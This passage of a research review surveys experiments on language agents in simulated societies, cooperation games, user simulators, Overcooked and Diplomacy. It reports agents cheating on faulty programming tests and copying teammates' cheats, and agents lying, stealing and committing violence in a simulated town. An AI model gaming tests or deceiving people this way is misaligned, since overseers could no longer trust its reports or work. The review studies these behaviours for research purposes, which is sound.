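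The researchers compared reinforcement learning with simple copying in situations that the imagined conversations didn't cover, such as a customer who dislikes the first suggestion. They played the customer themselves and showed the conversations to the same 12 people. In the travel task, overall satisfaction was 3.4 for the reinforcement learning agent and 1.9 for the one that copied all the examples. When a customer worried about the cost, only the reinforcement learning agent suggested something cheaper. The researchers used just three situations per task and chose them because they expected copying to fail, so the size of the difference may not be typical.

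The method's main weakness is in the second step, where the language model picks whether the agent will succeed and then writes a conversation to match. The agent therefore learns which conversations the model associates with success. If the model wrongly predicts that customers like pushy travel agents, the agent will learn to be pushy, much as the sales agent did in the simulator with the wrong figure for wary buyers. The 12 human raters' judgments give some reassurance about this. In both tasks, though, the user and the agent have the same goal, so the study doesn't show whether imagined conversations can teach an agent to deal with people whose interests conflict with its own.

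### Imagining the reply first

During a conversation, an agent can also imagine how its partner might react to what it says next. In 2023 Yu, Chen and Yu built a system called GDP-Zero that does this when trying to persuade someone to give to charity. Before each turn, a language model plays both sides of several possible continuations and estimates how well each would go, and the system uses these estimates to choose its next move. This requires no extra training, but the agent has to generate a lot of text that it never sends.

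In *Planning without Search* (2025), Hong, Dragan and Levine present a method that needs less computation. They train a small network on earlier interactions to estimate the likely good and bad outcomes of a planned action. The language model uses these estimates during its reasoning and can revise its plan. The method outperformed both prompting and ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks that included persuasion and a social deduction game.

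An agent that looks ahead during a conversation, rather than imagining everything beforehand, can take account of what its partner has already said. If a seller expects a wary buyer to give in and the buyer becomes colder instead, the seller can change its prediction on the next turn. But the first prediction still comes from the model's existing assumptions about people, and if the buyer walks out, the seller can't try again.

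## Tests of language agents in unfamiliar simulated societies

A language model that joins a group of strangers has to rely on its existing assumptions about people. Researchers can test how well those assumptions work by putting existing models into a simulated society without training them for it. The results give a baseline that any social training would have to improve on.

### The Concordia contest

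In the autumn of 2024, 25 teams entered agents in a contest based on Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. Each agent receives a description of its surroundings and responds with the action it will attempt. A language model called the Game Master determines what happens next, and a judge model turns the outcome into points. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes the contest's five kinds of scenario.

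| Scenario | What the players do | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality show** | Talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Defecting can pay |
| **Pub coordination** | Choose a pub to visit with friends | Each has a favourite, and pubs may close unexpectedly |
| **Haggling** | Agree on a price for fruit | Buyer and seller want different prices |
| **Labour action** | Decide whether to strike for higher pay | Anyone who keeps working still earns a wage |
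| **State formation** | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders | Each elder must also satisfy the people at home |

All the final agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Contestants changed only the code around it, which controls things like what the agent remembers and what it considers before acting. The contest therefore compared ways of using a model rather than training one. Much stronger models have since replaced Gemma 2, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

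Teams had two months to try out their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final versions on 14 hidden scenarios of the same five kinds, but with different times, places, partners and numbers of players. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes newcomers among unfamiliar agents.

Each agent earned points for its own success. These points also measured cooperation, because the organisers designed most scenarios so that a player could do well only by finding arrangements that also benefited others. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest possible result to 1 for the highest, the average score was 0.426. Agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five entries did clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent".

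The organisers ranked entries by Elo rating, as in chess. The first-round leader, in2ai_megamind, was rated 1588 and the baseline 1477. Under the usual Elo formula, the leader would beat the baseline about 65% of the time.

The top five entries and the baseline then played a final. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had come fourth in the first round. Its designer wanted it to look for common ground between the other players while considering its own expected profit. The first-round leader, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, finished last, below the baseline. Three other ranking methods put it fourth, so its exact position is uncertain, but it clearly did not remain the best agent when its partners changed.

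### Persuasion, norms and negotiation

Before the contest, the organisers listed the skills that each kind of scenario seemed to require. They later estimated how much each requirement affected the average agent's score. Requirements for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered it by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Smith and colleagues describe negotiation as a moderate success for some agents, and persuasion and norm enforcement as the main failures. A few agents may have negotiated well while the typical one struggled. The top agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

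These estimates can't separate the effects of individual skills very well. The organisers list persuasion as a requirement for every kind of scenario except haggling, so the apparent negative effect of persuasion may partly reflect other differences between haggling and the other scenarios.

Some failures had little to do with cooperation. Agents lost track of their goals or said one thing and did another, and sometimes the model produced no meaningful output. Several contestants found that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Contestants submitted only code and didn't train the model, so any overfitting probably came from adjusting that code to suit the public scenarios. Contestants also reported that the evaluation model changed partway through the contest, which made earlier scores harder to compare with later ones.

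### Rules that make cooperation pay

More capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price between $2 and $5. If the prices differ, both players get the lower price, but the one who named it gains an extra $2 and the other loses $2, so each has an incentive to name a price just below the other's.

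The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. When the games lasted a single round, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Defecting is the best way to follow that instruction in a single round, so we can't tell from these results how the models would behave without it. The results are a starting point for testing whether a self-interested agent will cooperate once the rules make cooperation worthwhile.

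Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules in four ways:

- **Repetition:** After each round, the same players have an 80% chance of playing another.
- **Reputation:** Partners change every round, but players can see what a new partner did in earlier rounds.
- **Mediation:** Players may hand their decision to a mediator, a program that follows a publicly known plan.
- **Contracts:** Players agree in advance to pay each other depending on what they do.

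The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which one to use. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator can have a similar effect by cooperating for both players if both hand over their decisions and, if only one does, defecting for that player.

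The following results are averages over the four games. On this scale, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|
| **None** | 7% |
| **Reputation, including the records of past partners' partners** | 23% |
| **Reputation, with the partner's own record only** | 32% |
| **Repetition** | 59% |
| **Mediation** | 70% |
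| **Contracts** | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation between rational players. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, as in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the players still have to reach the cooperative one. The models were evidently much better at this under some mechanisms than under others.

Reputation, the mechanism most like dealing with strangers, worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, so a good record brought little benefit. More information about a partner's past made the results worse, perhaps because the models had trouble using a long history.

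The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without any mechanism, the result fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. Selection for self-interest can therefore favour cooperation under the right rules. However, only the proportions of the six models changed, so no model learned anything in this simulation.

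The contracts also require someone who can enforce payment, and they don't guarantee a fair division. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too nice to the models that still defected.

All four games are well known to economists, and the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which probably appears most often in their training text. An agent in an unfamiliar society would first have to work out what game it was playing.

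### A shared store without a real dilemma

The pilot study by Downes and colleagues came closer to testing this. They wanted to know whether models that otherwise have nothing at stake would behave differently if they had a balance that carried over between periods. Groups of four agents drew materials from a shared store that partly refilled after each of eight periods. Each agent could request up to 36 units per period.

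The study used 540 agents, divided equally among three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro) and among three conditions. In the first condition, the prompt explained what the materials were for, but the amount an agent took had no lasting effect on that agent. In the second, each agent had a reserve of 50 units, which grew by whatever the agent took and shrank by 20 units per period. If the reserve ran out, the program removed the agent permanently. The third condition used the same story as the first but left out what happened to the materials.

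In the first condition, some agents took much more in the last period than in the middle of the game. Claude agents took 17.7 units more than their mid-game average, and Llama agents took 9.2 more. When the agents had a reserve to maintain, the increases were 6.0 and 0.6. The larger jumps resemble last-round defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

An agent needed 160 units to last eight periods, so one that began with a reserve of 50 had to take an average of 13.75 per period. The program would have granted any agent more than twice that, but 22% of Claude agents, 25% of Llama agents and 32% of Nova agents still ran out. Nova agents increased their requests over time, but often too late.

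After the last period, the surviving agents stated how much they would take for each of ten possible amounts taken by the others. No agent, in any of the nine combinations of model and condition, chose to take the maximum regardless of what the others took. In a similar exercise with people, which used a different game, about 30% were free riders.

Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the environment contained no real dilemma, which is a serious flaw. The program granted every request in full, even when the store didn't hold enough, and the store always refilled. No agent could harm another by taking too much, so there was nothing to free-ride on. The agents were responding only to the story of a shared resource, so the absence of free riders is not good evidence of how they would behave if that story were true. The questionnaire could also miss opportunism. It covered how agents would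 respond to each other's behaviour but not whether they would act differently in the final period, as some clearly had.

The insolvencies are more informative because running out was a real consequence in the simulation. They fit the idea that agents followed the cooperative script in the prompt and neglected the one constraint that affected them. But an agent that believed the store might collapse had a reason to hold back, and some agents may have miscalculated. The reserve also introduced several changes at once, including arithmetic, regular feedback and the threat of removal. A better test would limit requests to what is in the store and let it run out.

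### Five towns for fifteen days

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, gave agents far more freedom and time. They built a simulated town with over 40 locations and more than 120 tools that let agents talk, trade, vote, write blog posts, steal, punch each other or set fire to buildings. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents needed energy to survive. A proposal that won 70% of the vote at the town hall could change the rules or remove an agent.

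Each of five worlds began with ten agents and ran for 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, gives the number of crimes in the single-model worlds. Akkil and colleagues counted only the lies they could confirm from records, such as an agent's claim to have no credits while begging for more.

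| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Mixed** | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The Claude agents remained peaceful, cast 332 votes and approved nearly everything they voted on. They also told the most confirmed lies, partly because their society lasted longer. The Grok agents all died within four days but told confirmed lies at a similar rate, about one a day. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they never voted and died out after about a week because they neglected their own survival. Counting crimes alone would have made their society look almost as successful as Claude's.

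The mixed world is the most relevant to how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. The researchers compared how often each model broke the rules there with how often it did among copies of itself.

| Model | Share of actions that were crimes, own world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok** | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| **Gemini** | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| **Claude** | 0% | 0.04% |

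Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms around it. The drop for Grok is large enough to take seriously. The increase for Claude is three crimes in 8,168 actions, which is too few to show that worse-behaved agents influenced it.

Even the figure for Grok has other possible explanations. One attack can provoke many more in a world of ten aggressive agents, whereas the mixed world had only three Grok agents. Agents running on the same model also varied widely. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world broke the rules in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions, so the Gemini average depends heavily on which agents are in the group.

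The numbers for each world come from a single representative run. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but they don't give the results of the other runs. Because the ten agents react to each other for two weeks, and a single early fight can change the rest of the run, each run is closer to one observation than to ten. The researchers make no causal claims about the models. They also chose relatively cheap versions of these models, so the results are not a ranking of what each company can build.

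### How one agent's cheating spreads to others

In Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread the same way. Agents in the same place might also behave alike because they are responding to the same events. An experiment can separate these explanations by controlling what each agent sees.

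Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 such experiments, each with a plan fixed in advance, with a total of 20,111 agents. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

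When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, which labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those cheats came from real teammates, so the agents that saw one may also have had problems that were easier to cheat on. To rule this out, Vaid planted cheats in the record and changed one detail at a time. A single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. This is much stronger evidence of social influence than the comparison between towns in Emergence World, because the agents had the same problems and instructions and differed only in what they saw.

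Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites a 2026 finding by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance seems to give them permission or because it shows them how to pass the test, and Vaid found signs of both. When lone agents read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such statement. But agents also often copied cheats that the system had clearly rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance and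 penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

Honest teammates could limit cheating by warning the team early about the faulty test. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat hadn't been labelled in the record, but 82% cheated if the record already showed it as accepted. Honest work without a warning could increase cheating. In one experiment, none of the agents with an empty record cheated, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail.

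To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network and left all the work unlabelled. After three rounds, the share of agents that cheated reached 30% where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

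All these experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They are good evidence that one agent's misconduct can influence others, but they don't show how often misconduct would start on its own in a working team, or whether lying and theft would spread as easily as cheating.

Vaid also tested whether the cheating habit would carry over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models' weights never changed, so agents seem to have kept the habit mainly while the earlier exchange was still in their context.

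## Tests of simulation-trained agents with real people

Most of the agents described so far interacted only with other programs, even when their partners were unfamiliar. A smaller group of experiments tested simulation-trained agents with people. In the most informative of these for language models, people compared versions of the same assistant, each trained with a different kind of simulated user.

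### The user as the rule that moves the conversation

In a conversation, the user's next message determines what happens after each reply, much as a program's rules determine what follows each move in a game world. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the user as the environment's transition rule, which produces the next message from the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply. A language model playing a user tends to respond predictably, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An assistant trained only with the model has therefore encountered a small part of the range of conversations it will have with people.

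To measure how much this matters, the researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning and changed only the user simulator. Each conversation had a goal taken from a real chat, such as rewriting a text concisely. The simulator was given the goal, but the assistant had to infer it. After at most five exchanges, two judge models scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was its reward. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

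The four simulators in the main comparison all started from the same model, which has 14 billion parameters:

- **Role-play:** A prompt tells the model to act as a user with the given goal, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
- **Role-play with a real opening:** The first message comes from a real user, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** The opening is also real, and the prompt often adds a trait such as impatience or careless typing.
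- **Fine-tuned:** The opening is real, and the model has learned to write the later messages from the users' side of about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models.

### What 283 people preferred

The researchers then recruited 283 people to compare three assistants: the original, the one trained with the simplest role-play, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Each participant chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a new language as an adult, and worked on it for at least five turns with two anonymous assistants. At every turn, they saw both replies side by side and picked one. The conversation then continued from there. A tie counts as half a win.

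| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Role-play training against no extra training** | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| **Fine-tuned simulator against no extra training** | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| **Fine-tuned simulator against role-play training** | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Participants detected no effect from practice with the role-playing model and a modest effect from practice with the fine-tuned simulator, where the original assistant still won about four comparisons in ten. They often described the simulator-trained assistant's replies as personal and natural, though some found them too long. They liked the thoroughness of the role-play-trained assistant but often called it stiff.

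These figures reflect people's judgments of individual replies, not of whole conversations led by one assistant, because both assistants replied to the same shared conversation and either might have written any of its earlier assistant turns. Only one of the two training simulators was fine-tuned, and only that one began with real opening messages. The user study can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of the opening messages, but a larger automated test can.

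### Personas and larger simulators

That test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes only the last reply, and three judge models not used in training check it against about eleven requirements. Suh and colleagues also trained assistants with larger and smaller simulators.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the original assistant |
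|---|---|---|
| **None** | 51.1% | – |
| **Role-play** | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| **Role-play, real opening** | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| **Role-play, personas** | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| **Role-play, personas, newer 32-billion model** | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| **Fine-tuned, 7 billion** | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| **Fine-tuned, 14 billion** | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| **Fine-tuned, 32 billion** | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Real opening messages clearly helped, but they don't explain the fine-tuned simulator's whole advantage. The assistant trained with that simulator beat the one trained with a real opening and role-play 60.0% of the time. Personas added little, as the assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained on real openings alone, which is within the margin of error.

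Making the role-playing simulator larger didn't reliably produce a better assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a person. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion version beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 56.8% of the time. A larger fine-tuned model can probably imitate more of the variety in real messages.

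The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over simple role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The user study included only writing tasks, so its 58% figure may overstate the benefit for other kinds of work.

### Meeting an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on a separate set of chats from a different period and with different assistants. The table gives the judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

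| Assistant trained with | Tested with simple role-play | Tested with the second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **No simulator** | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| **Role-play** | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| **Role-play, real opening** | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| **Role-play, personas** | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| **Fine-tuned simulator** | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The four trained assistants score almost equally well with the role-playing user, but nearly ten points separate the best from the worst with the unfamiliar simulator. In another comparison, the gap between assistants widened over the conversation with the fine-tuned simulator but stayed about the same with a role-player. According to Suh and colleagues, earlier researchers usually tested an assistant with the same kind of role-player it had trained with, which would have hidden these differences.

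Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore a useful check, and it is cheaper than recruiting people. But it was better at ranking the assistants than at predicting how much difference people would notice. With the unfamiliar simulator, the role-play-trained assistant still scored about 12 points higher than the original, yet people had no preference between the two. The same models supplied the training reward and judged this test, so some of the 12 points probably reflect those models' scoring tendencies, as in the earlier work where judge scores rose faster than human ratings.

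### Practice or just better data?

Both the simulator and the assistant's improvement depended on real messages, so the assistant may not have needed the simulated practice. Suh and colleagues trained another copy of the assistant without a simulator. It read real conversations up to some point, wrote the next reply, and received a score for that reply alone. On WildBench, this copy met 61.0% of the requirements, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and won 49.3% of direct comparisons between the two.

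WildBench favours this simpler method because both involve a single reply to a fixed conversation. In full conversations with five simulators, the assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with all five, but by only 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. No human evaluators compared these two assistants. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a simulator grounded in human messages is better than one that isn't, but much weaker evidence that simulated practice is better than learning from the messages directly. This result fits Sotala's argument that a simulation needs outside data to correct it.

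The assistants were small, and the experiment was entirely in English. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment with an even smaller assistant of 1.5 billion parameters, the ranking on WildBench was the same, but the best current models may have less to learn from this kind of practice. The assistants succeeded by helping someone finish a piece of writing and had no interests that conflicted with the user's, so the experiment can't show whether simulated practice teaches an agent to bargain or to deal with bad faith.

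A newer kind of simulator rates each reply from the user's point of view. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained on these ratings did better than those trained with a separate judge, and training took less computing power. That result also comes from WildBench, not human preferences.

### Four ways in which simulated customers differ from people

Measurements of how role-playing simulators behave suggest some specific reasons they could be poor training partners. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer service tasks from an existing benchmark, such as changing a flight or returning an air purifier, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The service agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

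The simulators differed from people in four main ways:

- **Style:** They were wordier and more polite. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 1% of the time. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.
- **Information:** They gave more details at once. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to imitate users, included 4.8 order numbers, email addresses or similar details per message, while people included 2.6.
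- **Uncertainty:** GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0% and sounded certain about ten times as often as people.
- **Reactions to trouble:** They used less accusatory language and changed their approach more readily. GPT-4o proposed an alternative in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

In one airline task, for example, when the agent brought up the wrong booking, the human customer answered "No" and then repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and asked the agent to help find it.

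The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and as many as 77.8% with a simulator. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". They combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

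Simulated customers also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. Using a program to check the final result doesn't fully solve this problem. This benchmark's program compares the shop's or airline's database with the expected outcome, but people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the cases that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the cases that it marked as passes.

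These comparisons rely on crude word counts. The researchers counted accusations and changes of approach across the whole conversation, without checking that each one followed a mistake by the agent. They also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played the customer badly, which could have removed some of the most unruly behaviour.

### Does fine-tuning make simulators more realistic?

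UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index, below most of the ordinary models, and three other specialised simulators also did poorly. In the user study, by contrast, fine-tuning on human messages was what made a simulator useful, but the two experiments measured different things. Suh and colleagues measured how well a simulator trained an assistant for open-ended chat, and their simulator had learned from chats of the same kind. Customer service requires a simulator to follow a detailed brief, and Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models did badly because they followed such instructions poorly.

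Human data probably helps when it comes from the kind of situation the agent will face. Suh and colleagues expect the same problem with their own simulator. It learned from open-ended chats, so they expect it to struggle with a long brief about a customer's order. They also found that realism on one measure is a poor guide to a simulator's usefulness. Simulators that matched people in the length and meaning of their messages, and in when they ended a conversation, tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's word length or use of capitals made no apparent difference.

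Other work has found gaps between simulated and real users outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing, and reports large differences in the range of behaviour. As a first step, it proposes combining pairs of simulators that each capture something the other misses. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulators that represented some demographic groups and dialects more faithfully than others. An agent trained with them might serve the poorly represented groups worse.

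### Preparing for conflict with agreeable partners

Agreeable simulated partners could leave an agent unprepared for conflict even if it learns perfectly from them. Suppose a service agent has to refuse a refund and can do it curtly or patiently. A patient refusal takes longer, so with a calm customer it earns a reward of 0.8, while a curt one earns 0.9. An agent trained only with calm customers would therefore learn to be curt, but with an angry customer a curt refusal earns 0.2 and a patient one 0.7.

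| Share of customers who get angry | Curt refusal | Patient refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **2%, in simulation** | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| **30%, in reality** | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Training in this simulation would teach the agent to be curt, which would be wrong with real customers, and would give it little practice at calming anyone down. The agent could also learn to be too accommodating. If simulated customers never ask for more than they are owed, an agent that grants every request does as well as one that checks them, just as unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players behave the same until they meet a defector.

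These are inferences from how reinforcement learning works and from measurements of how polite simulators are. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any agents, and the assistants in the user study had no conflict to deal with.

The two attempts so far to fix this by telling the simulator to be difficult were discouraging. The personas in Suh and colleagues' experiment included an impatient user and had little effect. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A better prompt may exist, but developers would need recordings of real disputes to identify it.

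### From self-play to strangers in the kitchen

Researchers had met the same problem years earlier in Overcooked, the cooperative cooking game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some agents by self-play or with a population of other learning agents, and others with a model that imitated human players. The model was crude and sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so the researchers had it make a random move when this happened. They had about 16 recorded human games per kitchen, which they split between this model and a second one used for testing.

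Agents trained only with other agents did very well together but much worse with the simulated person. They had learned conventions, like the robots' swerving. In one kitchen, they relied on everyone walking around the counter in a particular direction and kept bumping into anyone who didn't. In another, they used only one of the two pots and stood waiting while their partner filled the other.

Sixty people then played with the agents. The agents trained with the human model did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the simulated person couldn't do. A simulation can therefore underestimate how well an agent will do with people, as well as overestimate it.

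Carroll and colleagues suspected that a single agent trained in many kitchens might learn habits general enough to work with people. Jha and colleagues later tested this kind of training. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained several agents by self-play in changing kitchens and saved each one at an early, middle and late stage of training. A new agent then practised with all the saved versions. It also had to predict the kitchen's state after each step, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move.

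In the final test, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of its five competitors had trained specifically for them. It still earned the most points, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. This is strong evidence that agents can learn to coordinate with people without human data, at least in this game. But none of the competitors had trained with a model of human play, so the experiment doesn't show that variety can replace human data altogether.

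Earlier attempts at varied practice had also improved play with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, the agent scored higher with 25 people than people scored on average with a human expert. This agent was among those that the 2026 method beat.

Training an agent with varied partners may still not prepare it for what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though onion soup earns points faster. An agent that had practised with many high-scoring partners spoiled that plan because none of those partners had favoured tomato soup. The partners in the 2026 experiment also learned only from the game's score, so they probably lacked such preferences too. Older agents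 can also fail when people do something slightly unexpected. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people put plates on several counters in the simplest kitchen, the agents released with the 2019 study stood in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

### Diplomacy and the habits of human players

In Overcooked, the players always share a goal. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe, but they need each other's help to win it. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

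Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without any human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the self-play guarantee applies. In the seven-player game, an agent that had learned from human games did extremely poorly among six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did badly among six agents that had learned from human games.

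Each group probably had its own way of cooperating, which the newcomer didn't know. If one side had simply been stronger, it should have done well in both cases. These opponents were programs that imitated people, so the experiment is indirect evidence about human players.

Starting from human games and then continuing with self-play helped, but the agent still drifted away from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept human play as a reference throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, has to weigh the value of a move against how unusual it would be for a person. In a simplified form, it chooses each move with probability proportional to

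human probability × e^(estimated value / λ)

A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, and a small one lets it pursue value more freely. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another, worth 0.1 more, 10% of the time. The agent picks the rarer move about 11% of the time if λ is 1, 23% if λ is 0.1, and almost always if λ is 0.01. Diplodocus uses a range of values for λ to predict the other players' moves and a low value to choose its own. It can therefore predict human play without having to copy human mistakes.

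The researchers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. In each game, one program played with six anonymous people. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and came first and third in an Elo ranking.

The Diplodocus tournament is better evidence about conflict than the writing or kitchen experiments, because people in Diplomacy can refuse to help an agent or turn on it. It is also better evidence than the bargaining tests with Deal or No Deal, in which training mainly taught the model to complete deals. But the tournament scored each player only on its own success, so the result doesn't show whether Diplodocus was a good ally to the people who helped it. The players also couldn't talk to each other, so Diplodocus never had to make a promise or explain breaking one.

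### From study participants to customers

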